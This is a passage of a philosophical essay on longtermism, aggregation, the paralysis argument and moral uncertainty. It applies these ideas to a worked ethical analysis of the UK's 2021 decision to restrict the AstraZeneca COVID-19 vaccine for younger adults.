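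The case threatens the principle only if rescuing Jones is not the better outcome, and Mogensen argues that it is not through a series of comparisons. Sparing a large group pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than sparing Jones his. Sparing a much larger group pain that is slightly milder again would be better still, and so on, until the people in the group are only missing part of a match. If "better than" is transitive, letting enough people see the match is better than rescuing Jones.

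We cannot use the same series to show that we *ought* to leave Jones there, because what one ought to do in pairwise choices may not be transitive. Mogensen borrows an example from Kamm and Frick:

- You ought to divert a train towards one man, killing him, rather than let it kill five people.
- You ought to let it kill the five rather than push the man in front of it, even if he would survive with a life barely worth living.
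- But it is not true that you ought to divert the train towards him rather than push him, since pushing him is better for him and worse for nobody.

The revised principle does not clearly avoid the problem of Jones. If we left him under the wires, we would only be allowing harm, so we might not break a constraint, and we would sacrifice nothing by continuing the broadcast. Greaves and MacAskill could count the duty to rescue him as a serious constraint, but their second premise would then be much harder to defend, because people dying of malaria today might have a similar claim on us.

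Mogensen thinks the non-identity problem is more important. In one example, Hiroko can conceive a child now, who will be born blind, or wait a year and have a different child, who will be able to see. Assuming that blindness lowers well-being, Mogensen accepts that it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but doubts that she has an obligation to do so.

Hiroko may have the blind child if her only alternative is no child, and she may have no child if her only alternative is the sighted child. Why, then, must she have the sighted child when she can have either? Perhaps she may have the blind child only when refusing would mean giving up motherhood. But it still seems wrong to forbid her to have the blind child even if she would be just as happy without children.

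Mogensen does not claim that this proves his view, because permissions are not always transitive either. You may break a promise to have lunch with a friend in order to save a stranger's life at great risk to yourself, and you may play video games instead of taking that risk, but you may not break the promise to play video games. Mogensen's explanation is that a reason can justify an act without requiring it. The chance to save the stranger justifies breaking your promise, but it does not require you to take the risk.

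On the view Mogensen explores, the goodness of a new person's life can justify having a child despite the burdens on other people, but it cannot make it wrong to remain childless. The prospect of a life full of suffering, by contrast, can require us not to create that life. This fits the thought that nobody has a complaint against Hiroko if she conceives now, because the blind child has a good life and could not have had a different one, and the sighted child never exists.

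He also argues that larger stakes would make no difference. If Hiroko may refuse to wait once, she may presumably refuse any number of times, and the total loss of value can be as large as we like. This step is open to doubt, because Tenenbaum's lift operator acts wrongly by bringing her dog every day, even though each ride would be permissible on its own. But Hiroko's case still suggests that high stakes create a duty only when they involve the right kind of reason.

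Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument would leave governments with much less reason to fight climate change than most of us believe they have. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and climate policy will change who those people are, so on this view their well-being could not create an obligation. This is a serious problem for the view, but governments could still have a duty to prevent a future full of misery or a disaster that would kill people alive today.

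### Chappell's defence

Chappell thinks the revised principle is extremely modest, since even an absolutist can accept it. He defends it against the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who holds that our duty to help others is inherently limited. On her view, we have to help often enough, but we may choose whom to help and how, even when choosing what is best for others would not require much sacrifice.

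Chappell replies with a case like that of the man who can summon a lifeguard by pressing an alarm. It would be indecent for him to refuse because he had chosen music as his cause. Suppose instead that he has two buttons, one that rescues a drowning stranger and one that supports the arts, and only the first he presses will work. Some people would let him choose the arts. But if the rescue button would prevent a genocide rather than save one stranger, he surely has to press it, so his freedom to choose shrinks as the stakes rise.

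This is a persuasive reply to Unruh, but not to Mogensen, because a genocide has victims who exist whatever the man decides. Chappell also addresses this difference, arguing that we can avoid having a miserable child for that child's own sake, although she will never exist if we succeed. He infers that we can also have reason to create happy people for their sake. Mogensen could accept this and still deny that such a reason ever requires us to act.

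Chappell also argues that a good person wants to do more than avoid wrongdoing. If one project would do vastly more good than another, breaks no constraint and requires no greater sacrifice from us, we have most reason to choose it, whether or not we call this a duty. That seems right for a philanthropist. The argument is less helpful to a government, because governments pay for their projects with taxes, and making people do their duty is easier to justify than making them do something admirable.

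### Tiny improvements for very many people

In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) describes a philanthropist who can either pay to treat ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that would kill all 100 million people in a country.

| | Treatment | Research |
|---|---|---|
| People whose prospects improve | 10 | 100 million |
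| Gain in each person's chance of survival | Almost 100% | 0.00005% |
| Expected number of lives saved | About 10 | 50 |

The research has five times the expected value of treating the ten patients. But a contractualist compares people's claims one at a time, and each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as that of anyone the research would help. Adding more people doesn't change that comparison. If the research gave each of 100 trillion future people the same benefit, it would save 50 million lives in expectation, and a contractualist would still treat the ten patients.

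An ex post view does not help much, because everyone in the country faces the same danger together, and Curran discounts each person's complaint by the same tiny probability. Limited aggregation does not help either, because a gain of 1 in 2 million is not comparable to near-certain rescue.

Curran concludes that on such views, funding a long-term project will often be impermissible when the money could save people who are dying now. She assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same kinds of complaints that we do, so her objection does not rely on the non-identity problem.

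Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, similarly concludes that strict opposition to aggregation favours the near and medium term, because efforts to improve the long term have a low probability of success, although such opposition at first seems compatible with a long-term focus. Karri Heikkinen thinks the conflict is so deep that strong longtermists should argue against these views about aggregation instead of adjusting their own.

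Greaves and MacAskill do argue against these views. They point out that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to the prospects of any other particular person, as does someone deciding whether to vote or join an important protest. Yet in at least some of these cases people clearly ought to act, and the natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall. Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified lives, as the philanthropist would. Mogensen adds that nobody should take seriously a view that requires us to cure one patient rather than vaccinate a population even if the vaccine would save trillions of people.

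A government may not need to settle this dispute, because reducing the risk of catastrophe would also benefit people alive now. Suppose that $1 billion lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and that the catastrophe would kall all 8 billion of them. The money then saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. The cost is 12.5 cents per person, and at $9 million per statistical life, the reduction in each person's risk is worth $90. Even if people in poor countries would pay much less than $90, the project would easily pass an ordinary cost-benefit test that excluded everyone not yet born. A contractualist could still object that each person gains very little, but the same objection applies to many safety regulations.

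### The paralysis argument

The long-run future also creates a problem for constraints themselves. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that a constraint against doing harm seems to forbid almost everything we do:

1. Suppose you drive to the supermarket to buy milk. You slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilises the egg, so there is a significant chance that you will change who is born.
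2. The new person will affect many others. American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime on average, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so a new motorist has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident. She will also change who is born later, and the effects will grow with each generation.
3. As far as you can tell, your drive will prevent as many deaths as it causes, since some dangerous drivers will never be born.
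4. But reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people. That is why you may not run over someone on a narrow path to rescue five people from drowning. The deaths you prevent therefore do not make up for those you cause.
5. If you stay at home, people will still die in accidents, but you will only have allowed their deaths.
6. The milk is trivial compared with these effects, so it cannot justify the drive.
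7. You should therefore do as little as possible.

Suppose that driving to buy milk eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. A consequentialist who counts every death equally can treat these as cancelling out and decide based on whether you need the milk. But if a death you cause counts ten times as much as one you prevent, the deaths you cause outweigh those you prevent by the equivalent of 9,000 prevented deaths (10,000 − 1,000).

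One could try to restore the balance by giving extra weight to benefits that we bring about ourselves. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with another example. Suppose you have a vial of medicine that you can either use to save one person or leave for someone else, who will use it to save five. If saving someone yourself mattered enough, you ought to use the medicine on the one, but clearly you should leave it for the five.

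The argument applies to good deeds too. If you save a child's life, you become causally responsible for everything she and her descendants do. MacAskill and Mogensen find the conclusion absurd and use it to show that something is wrong with the usual view of constraints.

### Ways to avoid paralysis

The natural response, suggested by the philosopher James Lenman, is that effects we cannot foresee do not matter morally. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means. We cannot ignore every uncertain harm, because that would let us endanger people recklessly. Nor can we ignore every harm below a fixed probability. Suppose you are about to press a button for a small benefit, and the risk of killing one person is just below the limit. If you then learn that the same risk is of killing a million people, you surely have to think again.

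A deontologist might instead say that you do not do harm when it happens only through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if a competitor will supply them. This seems right, but the trader knows what the dictator will do with the weapons, while you don't know what the people your drive brings into existence will do. The example therefore leaves open whether you do harm when the harm is both unforeseeable and the result of someone else's choice.

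Other accounts of doing harm require every link in the causal chain to be of the right kind. A chain that lasts for centuries probably contains a link of the wrong kind, so on these accounts you probably don't do the harm at the end of it. But suppose a magician shows you a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, and you know that a man in the front row will die if you press its button. If you press it, you kill him, however complicated the mechanisms are.

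The non-identity problem offers only limited help. Your drive might not harm people who would never have existed without it. But those people will injure others, and for hundreds of years many of the people they injure will be ones who would have existed even if you had not driven.

Staying at home might also count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you harm her rather than merely allow her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen consider such cases unusual. They add that if the argument does not require us to sit still, it probably requires something almost as bad, such as never making a plan.

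The most promising of these escapes appeals to each person's prospects. For any particular person, your drive is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it, so nobody is worse off in expectation and you get your milk. An ex ante contractualist can therefore permit it. MacAskill and Mogensen object with a version of Kamm's ambulance in which a computer, not the driver, refuses to brake for the pedestrian. They think the town is not permitted to buy this ambulance, even if it improves everyone's prospects. But the ambulance eventually runs over a particular person in front of it. Someone who requires a policy to be justifiable at every stage can reject the ambulance and still allow the drive, since no stage of the drive requires anyone to harm an identified victim. The same ex ante reasoning counts against longtermism, because it treats tiny changes in each person's prospects as unimportant.

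Tenenbaum's account suggests another reply to MacAskill and Mogensen, who assume that we should weigh each possible violation by its probability. Someone who thinks that constraints apply to kinds of intentional act can deny that buying milk is an act of killing or endangering anyone, whatever effect the trip has on traffic. Most deontologists would probably say this, but they would have to explain why the car journey that releases a deadly virus is different. A plausible explanation is that the driver knows that releasing the virus will kill someone who would otherwise have lived, and has no comparable reason to expect it to save anyone.

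### MacAskill and Mogensen's own response

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept much of the argument and argue that we should change our aims. The benefits of buying milk are small and immediate, so they cannot justify the drive. But if you are driving to a job where you help prevent a pandemic that could end humanity, the expected benefits are also long-term, and may be large enough to outweigh the harm.

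This way of avoiding paralysis permits only acts that serve the long-term future, so a person who followed it would have to devote her whole life to posterity. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this is extraordinarily demanding, but point out that consequentialism seems just as demanding. If deontologists have to choose between paralysis and such a life, they can no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding.

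Even these projects might not pass. Suppose again that causing a death counts ten times as much as preventing one. If a project's side effects cause a million deaths and prevent a million, the net harm is equivalent to 9 million lives. With 100 trillion future people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10 million saves 10 million lives in expectation, just enough to outweigh that harm. But if the side effects last as long as humanity does, and cause and prevent a trillion deaths, the project has to lower the risk by more than 9 percentage points, which hardly any project could do.

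The argument is also less of a problem for governments than for individuals, because it favours doing nothing, and a government has no clear equivalent of sitting still at home. If a ministry rejects a new bus timetable, it still runs the buses on the old one, which also affects who is born. Officials have no reason to expect more unforeseeable deaths from one timetable than from the other, so a constraint against causing such deaths counts equally against both. They can then choose between the timetables by their foreseeable effects.

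## A vaccination decision worked through, and what to do when theories disagree

In spring 2021, the UK had to decide whether to keep giving the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine to younger adults. The vaccine protected people well, but in rare cases it seemed to cause blood clots with a low platelet count. The choice resembles Programme A, except that the figures are real and the government had other vaccines.

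The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises the UK's health departments. In its statement of 7 April, JCVI (2021) advised offering healthy adults under 30 an alternative to the AstraZeneca vaccine if one was available. A month later, JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) extended the advice to healthy people aged 30 to 39, as long as this caused no substantial delay.

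### What the published figures add up to

The most widely used figures came from a Cambridge University group that specialises in explaining risks. The Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) compared the clots the vaccine would cause with the intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks. These are the April figures per 100,000 people:

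| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Admissions prevented, medium exposure | Admissions prevented, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

Low exposure means 2 new infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly the UK level in March. Medium means 6 and high means 20. The infection rate at high exposure is ten times the rate at low exposure, but the benefits are only about nine times as large, as one would expect if nobody catches the virus twice in 16 weeks.

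If a clot is as bad as an intensive-care admission, the vaccine did slightly more harm than good to people in their twenties at low exposure, and more good than harm to everyone else. By the end of April, however, new infections had fallen to about 0.6 a day per 10,000, according to the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). The estimated risk of a clot had also risen. Scaling the April benefits down to the lower exposure gives approximate figures for May:

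| Age | Admissions prevented | Clots caused | Net effect per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.2 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| 40–49 | 1.7 | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| 50–59 | 3.2 | 1.0 | +2.2 |

The result changes from negative to positive at the age of 40, where the JCVI drew its new line.

The clot estimates were uncertain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to JCVI advice*, the statistician Sheila Bird complained that officials had released no margins of error for each age group. She suggested that the rates had nearly doubled in a month partly because publicity led doctors to report older cases. The May figures seem to have been closer to the truth, since a later study of 220 cases, described in Scimex's *What do we know about blood clots after AstraZeneca?*, put the risk for people under 50 at about 2 per 100,000.

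It is also debatable whether a clot and an admission are equally bad. The Commission on Human Medicines' *Minutes of the Ad Hoc meeting held on Monday 10th May 2021* (2021) give 10.9 cases and 2.1 deaths per million first doses, so about 19% of people with clots died. To compare the two harms properly, an analyst would need the death rate among intensive-care patients of the same age. The sum also omits some benefits of vaccination, namely preventing long COVID and less serious hospital stays, and all protection after 16 weeks, while the clot risk comes only once.

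Experts who looked at the same evidence disagreed about vaccinating people in their thirties. The paediatrician Adam Finn told the Science Media Centre that the vaccine was clearly worth having at that age, because he expected another wave of infections. The regulator's expert group thought on 10 May that the risks to people under 40 probably outweighed the benefits, depending on the state of the pandemic. Six days earlier, according to the Commission on Human Medicines' *Minutes of the meeting held on Tuesday 4th May 2021* (2021), the group had said only that the risks might outweigh the benefits for people under 30, but on 10 May it recorded that its assessment had not changed.

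### The alternative was another vaccine

These calculations compare the AstraZeneca vaccine with no vaccine for 16 weeks, but most people under 40 could expect a Pfizer or Moderna dose instead. If an equally effective vaccine without the clot risk is available on the same day, choosing AstraZeneca adds that risk without preventing any more illness.

If the other vaccine comes later, the analyst has to count the admissions that occur during the wait. At medium exposure, the AstraZeneca vaccine prevents 8.0 admissions in 16 weeks per 100,000 people in their thirties, or 0.5 a week. It causes 1.5 clots, so waiting is better if the delay is shorter than three weeks. The same calculation gives these break-even delays, using the May clot rates:

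| Age | Very low exposure (0.6) | Low (2) | Medium (6) | High (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | More than 2 years | 38 weeks | 14 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 30–39 | 30 weeks | 9 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 40–49 | 11 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week | 3 days |

The calculation assumes constant exposure, which makes the longest delays unrealistic. The JCVI expected infections to rise quickly later in the year. But it forecast enough Pfizer and Moderna doses to vaccinate everyone under 40 without materially delaying the programme, so its advice passes the test easily. According to a government question-and-answer sheet published by Birmingham City Council (2021), the country was still on track to offer every adult a vaccine by the end of July.

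The table also suggests that people in their forties would have benefited from a short wait while infections stayed so low. The case for setting the cutoff at 40 therefore depended on supply and the expected wave as well as the risk of clots.

### Adding the protection of other people

Vaccinating a young adult also protects the people she might infect, a benefit the Winton Centre left out. The omission matters when the only alternative is to wait, but not when the choice is between two vaccines that are available immediately and reduce transmission equally.

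Suppose no other vaccine is available for 16 weeks and exposure is very low. Vaccinating 100,000 people in their thirties then does more good than harm overall if it prevents more than 0.7 admissions among other people. For people in their twenties, the figure is 1.7.

The April figures imply that about 0.8% of infections among unvaccinated people in their sixties led to intensive care. Vaccinating 100,000 people in their twenties would therefore have to prevent about 210 infections among people in their sixties to prevent 1.7 intensive care admissions in that group. If the older people had already had a vaccine that cut their risk of intensive care by 80%, the number would rise to over 1,000, although only about 670 of the young adults would catch the virus themselves in that time. Vaccinating 100,000 people in their thirties would have to prevent about 90 infections among unvaccinated people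 in their sixties, or about 440 if the older group had been vaccinated.

Most people over 60 had received a first dose by mid-March. So by May, protecting others was a weak reason to give the AstraZeneca vaccine to people in their twenties, though it might have been decisive for people in their thirties if they had no alternative.

### Means, consent and each person's prospects

The clots were a side effect, since the programme would have worked just as well without them. But causing even a few clots is hard to call proportionate when a safer vaccine is immediately available, so the doctrine of double effect supports the JCVI's advice.

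Vaccinating someone mainly to protect others is closer to using her. By Quinn's test, the programme would deliberately involve a healthy 25-year-old for other people's benefit, and on balance it would make her prospects worse. The JCVI had a principle against this. Lim (2025), the committee's COVID-19 chair, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry in *Second Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* that vaccination should on balance benefit the person who receives it, whether child or adult, and that it would not be acceptable, for example, to vaccinate a child primarily to protect an adult who could have the vaccine herself.

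The committee found this principle hard to apply to young people who lived with someone whose immune system was weak. According to minutes in *Third Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* (Lim, 2025), members agreed on 1 April to keep offering these young people the AstraZeneca vaccine, but said the risks needed to be explained to them very clearly because they were not personally in danger from the virus. Six days later, the JCVI published a statement preferring an alternative for those under 30.

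Consent can justify some of what the principle forbids. A woman may accept a small risk to protect her brother, just as she may give him a kidney. The JCVI also said that people could make an informed choice to have the AstraZeneca vaccine to be protected sooner.

But people could not make an informed choice until they were told about the risk. By 1 April, the committee thought the evidence was strong enough to warn the public, and Lim told officials that it wanted to do so as soon as possible. Officials decided to wait until after the Easter bank holiday, partly because the patient leaflets were not ready, and the warning came on 7 April. Anyone under 30 who had a first AstraZeneca dose between those dates consented without knowing that experts had found a higher risk at their age.

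Moral theories disagree about this delay. A consequentialist can defend it by arguing that a confused announcement might have frightened older people away from a vaccine that would save their lives. Lim still thinks that a coordinated announcement was better, even if it came a few days later. Someone who takes consent seriously can reply that protecting older people did not entitle officials to withhold a fact that a 25-year-old needed in order to decide about her own body. The government could have respected both claims by pausing first doses for healthy people under 30 over the weekend. This would have done little harm, because the programme had not yet reached most of them.

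The ex ante test, which is based on each person's own prospects, also supports the JCVI's advice. In May, a healthy 35-year-old had about a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of a clot from the AstraZeneca vaccine, which reduced her risk of intensive care over 16 weeks by about 0.8 in 100,000. If she could have the Pfizer vaccine that week, she could reasonably reject a policy that gave her only the AstraZeneca one. The new advice gave her the better option and took little from anyone else.

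For a healthy person in her thirties, the approaches compare as follows:

| Situation | Total benefit | Her own prospects | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vaccine is available now | Give the other vaccine | Give the other vaccine | Offer the other vaccine, with the facts |
| No other vaccine for 16 weeks, very low exposure | Depends on how much it protects others | Wait | May offer AstraZeneca, with the facts |
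| No other vaccine for 16 weeks, high exposure | Give AstraZeneca | Give AstraZeneca | May offer AstraZeneca, but not force it on her |

They agree about the UK's actual situation, but some disagreement remained over what to do if infections rose. Minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) show that the committee later discussed going back to the AstraZeneca vaccine for people under 40. Members thought that the balance of risks had not changed enough and that a reversal could reduce confidence in the programme. A consequentialist has to count loss of confidence as a reason, but it would not by itself show that the vaccine was bad for a particular 35-year-old.

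### If vaccination had been compulsory

If vaccination were compulsory, consent could no longer justify the risk. If the government had forced a million healthy people in their twenties to have the AstraZeneca vaccine in May, about 19 would have had clots and perhaps four would have died, while the vaccine would have kept about two out of intensive care over 16 weeks. The government could defend the policy only by its benefits to others, because the people vaccinated would face a net risk. An ex ante contractualist would reject the policy, and a moderate deontologist would accept it only if the benefits were much larger.

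The answer is less clear when exposure is high and there is no alternative. The vaccine would prevent about 25 admissions for every 1.5 clots among people in their thirties, so compulsion would be in nearly everyone's interest. Someone who thinks people have authority over their own bodies would still object, as she would to forcing any treatment on adults for their own good. The government would need to show that unvaccinated people endangered others and that persuasion had failed.

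In November 2021, the UK government made vaccination compulsory for people working in care homes in England, though it did not require this particular vaccine. In April 2026, the inquiry concluded that the decision was political and not based on clinical advice, according to The Independent's *Mandatory vaccine decisions ‘political and not led by clinical advice’* (2026). A moral argument for compulsion could still be sound, since clinical advice cannot settle whether care workers' duties to their patients outweigh their right to refuse. If ministers rely on such an argument, they have to make it openly.

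Compulsion would also strengthen the duty to compensate injured people. The claimants' law firm, Leigh Day, reports in *Covid Inquiry calls for reform of Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026) that the inquiry held that, even for a voluntary programme, the government must properly support those whom the vaccines seriously harmed.

### Weighing the theories by their credibility

An analyst may know every fact about a policy and still not know which moral theory is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. The simplest response is to follow the theory that seems most credible, but this ignores a large chance of being wrong. Someone who is 51% sure that a policy is slightly better than the alternative, and 49% sure that it is a serious injustice, has good reason not to adopt it.

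William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a different method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), at least for theories whose verdicts can be measured on a common scale. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it. One multiplies the choiceworthiness of each option under each theory by the theory's credibility, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total:

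EC(x) = c₁w₁(x) + c₂w₂(x) + … + cₙwₙ(x)

Here c is the credibility of a theory, expressed as a probability, and w(x) is the choiceworthiness the theory gives to option x. The formula has the same form as expected value, with theories in place of possible outcomes.

The theories agree about the UK's actual decision, so it does not require this method. Suppose instead that no other vaccine will arrive for 16 weeks and exposure is very low. The government can require 100,000 healthy people in their thirties to have the AstraZeneca vaccine, offer it to them, or wait. Vaccinating them all prevents 0.8 admissions among them and causes 1.5 clots. For illustration, assume that it also prevents 1.5 admissions among other people, and that half of those offered the vaccine will accept it.

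The analyst takes three views seriously:

- Utilitarianism counts every admission and clot equally. Requiring the vaccine has a value of 0.8 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.8, and offering it has half that.
- Moderate deontology agrees, except that it counts a clot caused by a compulsory vaccination as ten clots. Requiring the vaccine then has a value of 0.8 + 1.5 − 15 = −12.7.
- The own-benefit view, a strict form of the JCVI's principle, counts only effects on the people who have the vaccine, even if they consent. Requiring it has a value of 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7.

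| View | Credibility | Require | Offer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 60% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Moderate deontology | 30% | −12.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Own-benefit view | 10% | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −3.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The government should therefore offer the vaccine, even though the most credible theory favours requiring it. Utilitarians think a voluntary policy is only slightly worse than a compulsory one, while moderate deontologists think compulsion would be a grave wrong. If the own-benefit view stays at 10% credibility, utilitarianism would need about 88% for compulsion to be the better choice.

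The result is more sensitive to the weight on compulsion. If moderate deontologists counted a clot caused by forced vaccination as 1.7 ordinary clots or fewer, the method would recommend compulsion with the original credibilities. Analysts who use the method should report figures like these, because nobody can precisely determine that a theory is 60% credible.

### Do moral theories share a scale?

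The calculation assumes that one unit has the same value in every theory. Critics object that nothing makes this true. Utilitarianism determines how much worse two deaths are than one, and a deontological theory may determine how much worse murder is than lying, but neither determines how its units compare with the other's. The calculation would support compulsion if each of the moderate deontologist's units were worth less than about a nineteenth of a utilitarian's.

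One reply is that some theories overlap. The utilitarian and the moderate deontologist agree completely about the value of preventing an admission when no constraint is involved, so it is natural to treat that value as equal on both views. This seems right for these two theories, but it helps less with a contractualist, who compares people's complaints one at a time and may have no total to compare with theirs.

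Another reply is to put the theories on a common scale, for example by giving each theory's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. With the figures above, offering the vaccine scores 0.65, requiring it 0.60 and waiting 0.39, so offering still wins narrowly. This method gives equally credible theories equal influence, even when much less is at stake according to one than another. The scores also depend on which options are on the list, because adding a terrible one shrinks the differences between the others' scores. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer to equalise the spread of each theory's scores, measured using all the scores rather than only the highest and lowest.

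### When an absolutist theory swamps the rest

Suppose the analyst assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the view that the state must never force a medical treatment on a competent adult, whatever is at stake. If breaking this rule has a value of minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of compulsion is also minus infinity, so a view she considers almost certainly false determines the choice. If she also assigns any probability above zero to an equally absolute duty to protect the vulnerable, which forbids waiting, then both options have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity and the method cannot compare them.

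Like absolutism, a theory that gives full weight to trillions of future people can dominate the sum at very low credibility, even without infinite values.

If the analyst ignored theories below some minimum credibility, she could get rid of any theory by dividing it into enough versions, as with small risks. It is better to represent absolutism with finite numbers. An absolutist believes that no amount of good can justify forced treatment, and a ceiling on the value of good results, like the one Lee-Stronach and Lazar proposed, can express this without infinite values. The 0-to-1 scale also stops the swamping, because a theory with a credibility of one in a million can then change the total by at most one in a million. An absolutist may object that this makes an unthinkable act look like an ordinary bad option, but she can hardly expect someone who is almost sure that she is wrong to treat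 the act as unthinkable.

### Letting theories vote or bargain

If theories share no scale, the analyst can use only their rankings, combining them in a vote weighted by each theory's credibility. Utilitarianism has 60% of the votes, so under simple majority rule the government requires the vaccine. This is the same as following the most credible theory, and it ignores how the others rank the remaining options.

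MacAskill and his co-authors suggest a Borda count for theories that only rank options. With three options, each theory gives two points to its favourite, one to the next and none to the last. The analyst multiplies these points by the theory's credibility and adds them up for each option. Offering the vaccine, the compromise, wins with 1.3 points, against 1.2 for requiring it and 0.5 for waiting.

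The result can change when someone splits an option in two. Suppose the government could enforce the requirement with either a large fine or a small one. Utilitarians prefer the large fine because more people will comply, and the other two views prefer the small one. With four options, the large fine gets 1.8 points and the voluntary offer 1.7, so compulsion now wins although nobody has learned anything new about it. The analyst can avoid this by counting similar options as one, but she has to decide which options are similar.

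Nick Bostrom has suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its credibility and delegates can trade across many decisions. Those who oppose compulsion might accept a larger budget for vaccine research, which they care less about, in return for keeping vaccination voluntary. This makes it harder for a theory with few seats to control every decision. But the outcome depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the government then waits, supporters of the own-benefit view can refuse every deal that involves giving the vaccine. If it follows the majority, the utilitarians have little reason to compromise. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt found this approach somewhat less prone to domination by improbable theories, but tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness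 is better.

All of these methods were designed for one person who is unsure what to do. A government acts for millions of people who disagree, many of whom are certain of their views, and a citizen forced to be vaccinated has little reason to care that an official found utilitarianism 60% credible. The analyst can tell the minister which options do well across a wide range of weights and how far the weights would have to move to change the answer, but people accountable to the public should choose the weights.
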